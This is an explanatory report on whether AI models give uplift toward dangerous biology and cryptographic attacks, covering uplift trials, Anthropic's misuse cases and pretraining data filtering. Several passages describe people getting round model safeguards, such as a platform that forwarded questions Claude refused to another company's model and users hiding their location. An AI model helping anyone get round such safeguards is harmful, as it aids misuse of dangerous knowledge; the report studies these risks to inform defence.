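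The panel found that the attack does not break the two standards. The attack's constants are so large that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the standards' smallest versions. Older attacks need far less computation, but even they are far from practical. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components, so the new algorithm's advantage at large n doesn't apply to them.

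The panel expects others to improve the attack soon, but it is unclear whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems. It also advised choosing the highest security level an application can support and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace a broken scheme. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices fell, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

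No document contained this attack, so a developer could not have filtered it out of Claude's training data. At most, the developer could have removed the mathematics behind the attack, which people who design and test cryptography also need.

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and, according to the companies, pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

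The National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports this argument, although they have not disclosed whether they found the same ones.

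Withholding a method gives defenders time, but another model could still work it out from public mathematics. Knowing that a weakness exists also helps people find it. The Livermore physicists said that one of their advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos was knowing that a bomb could be built, and people who attack the older cryptography now know that it has a weakness.

Safety therefore depends on how quickly everyone replaces the affected systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. A June 2026 memo, described in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, until the end of 2031 to replace digital signatures in those systems, and until 2035 for everything else. On December 2, US security agencies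 called for a faster switch.

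## How much models help people with dangerous biology

Growing a pathogen takes laboratory work in which many things can go wrong, whereas a cryptographic attack works once the mathematics is right. Researchers therefore judge how dangerous a model's biological knowledge is by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the other resources they have, such as a search engine. People with and without the model can all search public sources, so the comparison also tests the claim that a model adds nothing because the information is already public. Uplift studies range from written questions to weeks of laboratory work, and the largest benefits measured so far have been on written questions.

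### Troubleshooting questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by SecureBio, has 322 questions about virology experiments that have run into problems. Each question lists statements, and the test-taker must pick every true one. About three dozen leading experts took portions of the test in 2025 and averaged 22 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

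That average sounds worse than it is, because one wrong judgement makes the whole answer wrong. If every question had six statements and a test-taker judged each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the score would be p⁶, the same formula as exact-match scoring of a six-token answer. Someone who judged about 78 percent of the statements correctly would score about 22 percent, and someone who judged 91 percent correctly would score 57 percent.

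In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By spring 2026, the newest models scored between 55 and 61 percent, about as well as teams of top virologists.

The questions describe each problem in the technical language of someone who already knows which details matter. The test therefore measures the quality of a model's advice, but not whether a beginner would notice the problem, describe it properly and carry out the remedy.

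### Novices with and without models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners with questions like these. ("In silico" means on a computer.) The study, by SecureBio and the American AI company Scale AI, covered eight sets of tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did written tasks over two months, alternating between using models and using the internet alone. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks, typically one each, either with models or with the internet alone. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

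The paper's headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. If a share p₁ of answers is right with a model and a share p₀ without one, the odds ratio is

OR = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)]

When a model helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the simple ratio of accuracies, p₁/p₀. For example, a rise from 20 to 50 percent multiplies accuracy by 2.5 and the odds by 4. In the study, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, a factor of about three and a half.

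On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet alone and 27.7 percent with models, while the experts scored 22.2 percent. All-or-nothing scoring makes the novices' gain look larger. With six statements per question, judging 81 percent of the statements correctly instead of 61 percent could produce the same rise. But novices with models also came closer to the right answers under a measure that gives partial credit, so the scoring doesn't explain the whole gain.

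Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use models, while Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave the novices ample time. The written results also come from only ten people, and some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, which most novices lack.

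On most tasks, the best model alone outscored novices who could use several models. On LAB-Bench, a collection of biology questions, the best model scored 60.5 percent and the assisted novices 42.2 percent. The novices evidently ignored good answers or failed to ask for them. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where assisted novices scored 27.8 percent and the best model 21.1 percent. However, a few participants had found questions from that test online, and the researchers stopped using it early.

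Safety measures hardly slowed anyone down. Nearly 90 percent of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial to find out whether help of this kind carries over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

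The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence but used harmless materials. The participants received goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The trial's three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five people without them (6.6 percent) completed all three. This difference is not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models considerably reducing people's chances of success or more than doubling them.

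The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 90 percent power, meaning a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect they assumed if it was real. They assumed that models would raise the completion rate from 18.8 to 40.4 percent. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted lower rates, 12 and 27 percent, but these were still far too high. Only 6.6 percent of the internet group finished, so the trial had just a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean that models nearly doubled the completion rate, to about 12 percent. Even for an odds ratio of 3, or a rise to about 17 percent, the power was only 73 percent.

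The other outcomes suggest a modest benefit. In the models group, 68.8 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 percent of the models group and 62.5 percent of the internet group succeeded, which is a statistically significant difference. This second result deserves some caution because the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, and excluding dropouts can bias a trial. The models group also grew cells about six days earlier on average.

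Two further analyses used more of the data. Pooling all five tasks gave an estimate that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The second analysis divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the models group than of the comparison group completed the step. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after the low completion rates had become clear, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. But the results are consistent enough to make a small benefit more likely than none.

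How people used the models helps explain why the benefit was small. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Participants who used models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with models lost faith in them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

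The trial began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with their safety filters switched off. GPT-5 became available only about six weeks into the eight-week trial. These models are now well over a year old. Joe Torres, a senior author of the study, told the Hindustan Times that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences, one of the main problems in the trial. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026.

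The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately, without having to use the product of one in the next. Finishing all three core tasks therefore didn't prove that someone could complete a real project alone. But an attacker might have more time than the trial's eight weeks. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

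Risk would probably rise more slowly than uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which models made people five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a judgement, but it fits the fact that knowledge is one of several barriers.

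### Government tests and newer models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, is more worrying. The institute, a government body, wrote its own open-ended questions and keeps them private. Biologists with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 percent on the biology questions, and the best models scored up to 60 percent higher, or about 61 percent. On laboratory troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44 percent, and the best models scored almost 90 percent higher than that.

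The institute also asked people without a scientific background to write plans for a difficult virology experiment. Those with a model had odds of writing a feasible plan 4.7 times as high as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If, for example, one in five people could write a feasible plan with only the internet, slightly more than half could with a model. The institute graded the plans on a ten-point scale, where a plan scoring below five lacks an essential component. It also checked in a laboratory that some of the plans would work.

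The UK AI Security Institute gives less detail about its evidence on practical work. It reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. This seems to conflict with the Active Site trial, where heavier use made no difference. But the institute gives no success rate for a group without models, so its finding doesn't show how much models help. The link between use and success may also arise because persistent people both ask more questions and succeed more often.

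There is less evidence about trained biologists, who may matter more. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, told the Hindustan Times that people with advanced degrees might gain more than novices. In Anthropic's own tests, experts with its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than experts with only the internet. Every plan still contained an error that would have made the experiment fail, and the models tended to encourage unworkable ideas. These tests involved only written plans, and a laboratory trial with experts would be much harder to design and run.

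Models can now also operate other software, which none of the trials with novices examined in depth. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that do some biological design work themselves, whereas earlier models could only explain to a person how to use the tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent combined with specialised biological software may have abilities that don't show up when developers test the two separately. (The forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped to fund the Active Site trial.) Tests of separate facts can likewise miss what a model can do by combining them.

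### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how some people have used models outside trials. Five of its cases concern scientists whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons.

| Subject of the research | Claude's part |
|---|---|
| changing the chikungunya virus, with plans to work at a military institute | filters blocked help with a grant application; Claude later helped edit research documents |
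| how bird flu adapts to mammals | study planning, data analysis and editing, using only weaker models |
| how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| a catalogue of animal venoms, aimed at painkillers and other drugs | helped build the catalogue and software for improving the molecules |
| redesigning toxins for a national research programme | helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports |

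These cases don't show that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and it says the cases are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats". Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, told Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) that nobody can tell from this information how, if at all, the research was related to a weapons programme. All the pathogens are current threats to public health, so there are good reasons to study them, and armed forces also sponsor research to protect their troops.

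Several users hid their location or identity, perhaps for innocent reasons. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their countries, and Koblentz points out that scientists might evade the restriction simply because they want the best tools for their work.

The cases don't measure uplift either. Nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without Claude, and all of them were already trained. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mainly clerical. Its filters had kept the researcher on older models that can't do expert-level biology. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a scientist a lot of time, but it isn't evidence that the scientist can now do an experiment they couldn't do before.

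The five cases also do not show how common such work is, because Anthropic picked out notable examples. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases do show that trained scientists want these models enough to get around the restrictions. In the chikungunya case, the researchers used a platform that sent another company's model the questions Claude would refuse.

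### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

Many experts doubt that better answers from a model would enable a novice to make a weapon, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and intuition that people gain from experience and find hard to write down. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for the best. The article adds that nobody can learn from textbooks alone how to diagnose and fix a delicate experiment that has failed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who interviewed people from cold war weapons programmes, says AI brings its own problem, because people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad.

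In October 2026, SecureBio scientists disputed how much protection the need for tacit knowledge gives. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that take very different lengths of time to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn, by their estimate |
|---|---|
| basic manual techniques | days with supervision, weeks without |
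| following a written procedure in order and on time | weeks to months |
| recognising common failures | weeks to months |
| adapting a procedure to local conditions | months to years |
| diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. Many people have these skills. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and 7,500 students a year, including some still at school, enter an international competition to engineer biological systems.

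The Active Site trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the participants without models learned to grow cells, a task that experts had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. But even the most basic technique took time to learn without supervision. Few people passed the first task, measuring small volumes accurately, so the researchers relaxed the requirement for moving on.

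Hardly anyone finished the core tasks, and a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only reason. Choosing the right DNA fragments and materials takes information, and models often got it wrong. Better models could remove that obstacle without improving anyone's lab skills. The trial therefore doesn't prove that a lack of tacit knowledge stopped the novices.

The main dispute is whether the easiest dangerous route really needs only basic skills. Jia and colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but nobody can publish a demonstration. If they are right and hundreds of thousands of people already have the skills, a lack of skill can't be what has kept attacks so rare, and other barriers, including motive, must be much of the reason. Giving more people the same skills would then add less danger than it first appears, though it would still increase the number of people who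 could carry out an attack.

### How high scores fit with a null result

Novices gained much more in the Scale AI study than in the laboratory trial. The age of the models can't explain the difference, because both studies used much the same models. The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the laboratory trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

The tasks also differ in how many steps must succeed, and help with one step makes little difference to someone who fails at the next. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that people without models would succeed at the three core tasks 53, 58.5 and 42 percent of the time. If the tasks were independent, only 13 percent would complete all three. The planned figure was 18.8 percent because people who are good at one task tend to be good at another.

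Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory than on a test. A model can beat nearly every expert on the Virology Capabilities Test and still get 40 percent of the questions wrong. Each wrong answer on the test loses one mark and doesn't affect the next question, but wrong advice in a laboratory can waste days of work, and a novice may not realise that the advice was the cause. A trained biologist can tell good suggestions from bad ones, so the same model may be more useful to them than to a novice.

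Finally, a test measures what a model can do when someone asks it the right question, and the novices in both studies used models less skillfully than that. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a beginner doesn't know how to describe. This part of the gap could close quickly as people gain practice, or as models get better at requesting missing information. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* observes that models are already becoming more useful across the whole sequence of steps, not just on isolated tasks.

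High scores are therefore good evidence that a model has useful knowledge, and the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. We can't infer from either result what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

### Recalling facts or combining them

None of these studies set out to measure whether models help by recalling facts or by combining them, but a few results bear on the question. In one of the Scale AI tasks, a demanding computer exercise in virus design, all the participants received the key scientific paper. People who used models scored 53.4 percent and people who didn't scored 58.2 percent, so the models gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper removed the need to search the literature, which is where a model would have helped most. If so, much of the uplift on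 such tasks comes from finding the right source. However, the evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and didn't give the models the paper, and because the models sometimes refused to help.

In the laboratory trial, models similarly did well at describing a common procedure, which many documents explain, and badly at working out which fragments and materials a new design needed. The UK AI Security Institute found in late 2025 that models could locate the right DNA sequences in online databases from only a general description of the goal, but struggled to put the pieces together in the correct order. Both results suggest that the models of 2025 were better at recalling and finding biological facts than at combining them into a finished design.

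Other results suggest that models do more than look things up. Novices who could search the whole internet scored only 5.1 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, and experts who could also use it scored 22 percent, so most of the answers can't be easy to find. A model that answers correctly may have read an obscure source, or it may have worked out the answer from several better-known ones. In the Scale AI study, models also made people much more likely to correct a major error in their work, but not to do more research of their own. Correcting an error often means applying general knowledge to a particular case, which is a modest form of combination. (Another language model did the counting here, so the figures are rough.)

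The balance has probably shifted since then, because newer models are much better at combining facts and can search for what they don't know. Measuring it would require a different kind of experiment. Researchers could give both groups all the relevant papers, so that any remaining advantage came from combining the facts. They could also compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included the specialist literature.

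## Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous facts by removing selected material from the data before training, which is called data filtering. Most other safeguards act on a finished model, by training it to refuse certain requests or by screening its answers. These leave the knowledge in the weights, where determined users can often still reach it. A model that never read the material can't repeat it, but it might still work some of it out from the remaining text.

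By 2025 several companies had mentioned filtering hazardous material out of their pretraining data, but none had published exactly what it removed or how it checked the result. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) published their filtering and testing methods in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered text and compared the models' knowledge.

### A keyword list, then a classifier

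The filter started from 24,453 biology papers on subjects close to biological weapons. The papers belong to a benchmark called WMDP-Bio, which tests proxy knowledge, meaning harmless knowledge close to a dangerous subject. Researchers can publish results on proxy knowledge without publishing the dangerous knowledge itself.

O'Brien and colleagues used a Llama model to extract scientific terms that seldom occur in ordinary text from about 15,000 of these papers, then to check that each term was relevant. They dropped the terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A program then searched every training document for these terms, a step that takes almost no compute. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92 percent of the total, went straight into the training set.

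The keyword list caught 98 percent of the unwanted documents in a test set, but when the test included ordinary web pages, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A news story about a vaccine trial can easily contain two of the terms.

The next step was therefore a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 examples to estimate how likely a document is to cover the unwanted subjects. Nearly all the original examples were scientific papers, but the same facts appear on the web in many other forms, so another model rewrote papers as lectures, exams and articles. The classifier read only the documents the keyword list had flagged. It scored each document in chunks and rejected it if any chunk scored above a cutoff.

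O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They set the classifier's cutoff at 0.0105, so an estimated chance of about 1 percent that a document was on the unwanted subjects was enough to reject it. The keyword list alone removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. With a classifier cutoff of 0.5, which they also tried, the two steps together removed only 0.94 percent. The classifier therefore rated only about one in nine of the documents flagged by the keyword list as more likely than not to be on the unwanted subjects.

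Using both steps throughout increased the computation needed for training by 0.83 percent. About half of the increase came from rewriting the example papers, which a developer would have to do only once.

### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a final phase, included much more science and many questions with answers. The filtered models trained twice on some of the remaining text to reach the same total.

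| | No filter | Keyword list throughout | Keyword list, with the classifier added in the final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| documents removed, main phase | 0 | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| documents removed, final phase | 0 | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| proxy knowledge, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| proxy knowledge, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| general ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

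Guessing gives 25 percent on both tests of proxy knowledge. The four general tests cover exam questions, physical common sense, reading comprehension and everyday situations. The filters barely affected the average score across them, but the keyword list alone lowered the score on the exam questions, some of which are about biology, by 1.7 points.

A test-taker can score 46 percent on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 of its 1,273 questions, which three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also tried a format in which the model never sees the options together. Instead, they measured the probability the model assigned to each option as a continuation of the question. In that format, the filtered models did no better than guessing.

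When the answer options were visible, the filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. They may have used test-taking tricks that the filtering didn't remove, or they may have worked out some answers from the ordinary biology left in their training data. A failed experiment favours the first explanation. O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite the papers so that the biology was false, hoping to teach the filtered models errors, but training on the false papers often raised their scores, so the scores must measure something besides knowledge. This doesn't settle the matter, because the format without visible options is hard even for the unfiltered model and could miss faint knowledge.

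Extra practice with multiple-choice questions raised the scores of one filtered model and the unfiltered model by about two points each. This left a gap of nearly ten points, so unfamiliarity with exams doesn't fully explain why the filtered models scored lower.

These were small models by the standards of 2026. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the full benchmark, so even that model had learned only part of the material. They couldn't test whether a much more capable model would have inferred the material that the filter removed.

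### Supplying the missing facts in context

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing facts when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the unwanted subjects, then asked models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up and use what the filter removed.

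O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search, so such a model may add little. This is too reassuring, because models contributed a lot in the identification experiments by judging what a search had found. On the other hand, the test was easy. Claude was told to write questions that a layperson could answer from the abstract, so the models only had to find the answer in the text. Combining ten papers from an unfamiliar field is much harder, and a filtered model might do it badly because it lacks the background. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test this.

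Circuit breaking did help here. It is extra training that scrambles a model's internal state whenever the model processes an unwanted subject, and models with this training had trouble answering even when given the abstract. Filtered models can still use material they are given, which is a weakness, but developers can also make use of it. A company could offer a filtered model to everyone and connect it to a specialist database only for users it trusts.

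### Filtering larger models

Filtering would be of little use if it worked only on small models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of several sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Models this small show no measurable dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge instead and tried to leave the rest of biology intact.

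Rathi and Radford compared two ways of filtering. One removes whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The other labels every token and hides only the medical ones, so an article on farming keeps everything except its sentence about food poisoning. Models can learn from short fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from the few French phrases inside English documents. To remove such fragments, a document filter must also discard a lot of harmless text.

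The measure of success is a compute slowdown. If a filtered model trained with computing power C predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a smaller amount C′, the slowdown is C/C′. For the largest models it was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering. On two sets of medical exam questions, filtered models scored close to chance. Their free-form answers were often nonsense, including a claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Scores outside biology and medicine didn't fall, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

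The slowdown grew with the size of the model. Suppose the loss on medical text falls as C^(−α) for unfiltered models and as C^(−β) for filtered ones. Setting the two losses equal gives

C/C′ ∝ C^(1 − β/α)

Rathi and Radford found that filtered models improve more slowly, so β is smaller than α and the slowdown grows with computing power. If β were half of α, for example, training with 100 times the computing power would make the slowdown ten times larger.

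But the filtered models still improve. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train and learned some proxy knowledge. If a 7,000-fold slowdown applied there, a filtered model trained with about 2 × 10²⁶ operations would match it. The trend suggests that the slowdown would be far greater at that scale, but Rathi and Radford did not test models near it.

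Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from examples it finds with a search tool. A filter will always miss some passages. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens, and when they deliberately added errors, even a small increase made the filter much weaker. A stricter cutoff can make up for a poor classifier, but it also somewhat impairs everything else the model learns. Even if the trend reverses, they expect filtering to remain somewhat useful, because a model that lacks the background has to reason at length in its chain of thought, where a monitor can read it.

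In these experiments, token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, despite the missing medical material. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easy. It had more trouble distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't use token filtering to allow some removed subjects and refuse others.

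### Growing back from permitted data

A classifier finds text about a subject, which isn't quite the same as text that teaches an ability. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some influential passages may look harmless and get through the filter. The permitted text as a whole may also imply what the filter removed, which is more troubling for a developer.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines how well filtering works in these models and whether its effects last. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on millions of such strings by guessing hidden letters, much as an ordinary language model guesses the next word. This teaches it which changes a protein tolerates, so it can predict how a mutation will affect a protein without having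 seen any laboratory measurements. Developers of such models already filter their training data. Evo 2's training data, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. They scored each model by how well its ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory measurements, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With the full data, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest on viral proteins. Without viral proteins in training, the largest model still scored 0.071 higher, about 36 percent of the gain with the full data. On other proteins, the models trained without viral proteins got 99 percent of the gain with the full data.

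The likely reason is that all proteins obey the same chemistry. A mutation that stops a protein from folding will usually ruin it, whether the protein belongs to a virus or a mouse. This explanation fits the results from the two largest models, where the filter did more harm to predictions of a virus's fitness, which depends on its way of life, than to predictions of its proteins' stability.

The 36 percent figure is uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 13 to 60 percent, and Maiwald and colleagues could train only one model for each combination of size and data. Their filter also left in proteins from other organisms that closely resemble viral ones. Part of the gain may come from these similar proteins rather than from general rules, in which case models would regain less of the lost ability after stricter filtering. Maiwald and colleagues also trained models with a stricter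 filter, but the 36 percent figure applies to the looser one.

The models showed less sign of regaining lost ability on their original task of guessing hidden letters. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families, a model with 650 million weights did worse on those families and about as well as before on the rest. Each family's sequences seem to contain details that a model can learn only by training on them, whereas judging a mutation can rely more on what proteins have in common.

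These results are consistent with Rathi and Radford's. The loss from filtering grew with model size, reaching 0.124 on viral mutations in the largest model, because the filtered models improved more slowly than the unfiltered ones. A developer who compares each filtered model with an unfiltered twin will therefore conclude that the filter works better at each new size, even though a large filtered model may still reach a level of ability that the developer has decided no model should have.

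Later training can also restore what a filter removed, and in the protein models even training on permitted data brought part of it back.

O'Brien and colleagues guess that filtering works better on abilities that depend on exact scientific facts, because those facts come from a small number of documents that developers can remove. Being abusive takes no special knowledge, and earlier researchers who filtered toxic text out of training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. The protein results suggest that scientific abilities also vary in how well filtering can suppress them. Filtering should work best on arbitrary details, such as which of several similar materials happens to work, and worst on anything that follows from general principles the model has to learn for other reasons.

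### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is at the unfavourable end of that range because it draws so heavily on ordinary programming. In October 2026 Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, announced that it had removed material on cyberattacks while developing Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company was about to publish the model's weights, after which it could not monitor the model's use or withdraw it. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed the material from the data for a middle stage of training and from the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, but kept general programming in both.

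Moonshot tested the resulting model on finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (The Indian Express) reports that the released model scored 81 percent, while a similar version trained with the material left in scored 90.5 percent. Removing the material therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored only 33 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

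These scores suggest regrowth on a large scale but don't measure it. From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the score rose by 57.5 points with the material included and by 48 without it, so more than four fifths of the gain occurred despite the removals. The comparison between K3.1 Pro's scores of 81 and 90.5 is reasonably clean, since the two versions were similar apart from the removals. The comparison with K3's 33 is only suggestive because, as news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* explains, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3. It began with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, and the reported removals concern only the later stages of training. The extra training may have taught it to use that older knowledge better. It also became better at long programming tasks, which would help with hacking regardless of the filter. To measure regrowth, Moonshot would have had to remove the material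 from the first stage of pretraining as well.

Other developers can learn from this result what to expect from a late and partial filter. Moonshot said that it aims not to release open weights that would extend the limits of hacking ability. By that standard, a loss of 9.5 points may be useful because it could keep the model behind the strongest closed models, though it is still a far better hacker than the model it replaced.

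### Restricting a narrow band of biological data

Removing a subject from the training data also takes it away from people with good reasons to ask about it. A doctor would get little from Rathi and Radford's filtered models. They suggest that a developer could give the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, without training a second model from scratch.

Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Science* in February 2026 to act earlier, by controlling the data themselves. Their scheme sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, a name that echoes laboratory biosafety levels. The level depends on how much training on the data could be expected to help an AI model gain a dangerous ability. Data at the lowest level stay open to everyone, and controls tighten with each level. Most biological data would remain unrestricted, and the strictest rules would cover only a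 small part.

One reason to restrict only a narrow band of data is that biology depends on shared data, most of which would do little for anyone planning harm. Another is that most of the viral sequences Maiwald and colleagues used are already in the public domain, and nobody can recall them. Rules can still cover measurements that laboratories have yet to make, and the scheme includes such rules.

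The protein experiments give this idea some support. The narrowest filter that Maiwald and colleagues tried left out only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which make up 0.11 percent of the database. The widest left out all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 42 times as many. In models with 650 million weights, the narrow filter raised the loss on viral proteins by about 0.15 bits per amino acid and the wide one by about 0.23, so the narrow filter achieved nearly two thirds of the wide one's effect. However, the wide filter's advantage grew in larger models, and most of the damage was to predictions for a single family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted unusually well. Maiwald and colleagues add that controls of the kind Bloomfield and colleagues propose might affect predictions only for the virus families they cover. That would leave other research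 unaffected, but it would give no protection against viruses from families left off the list.

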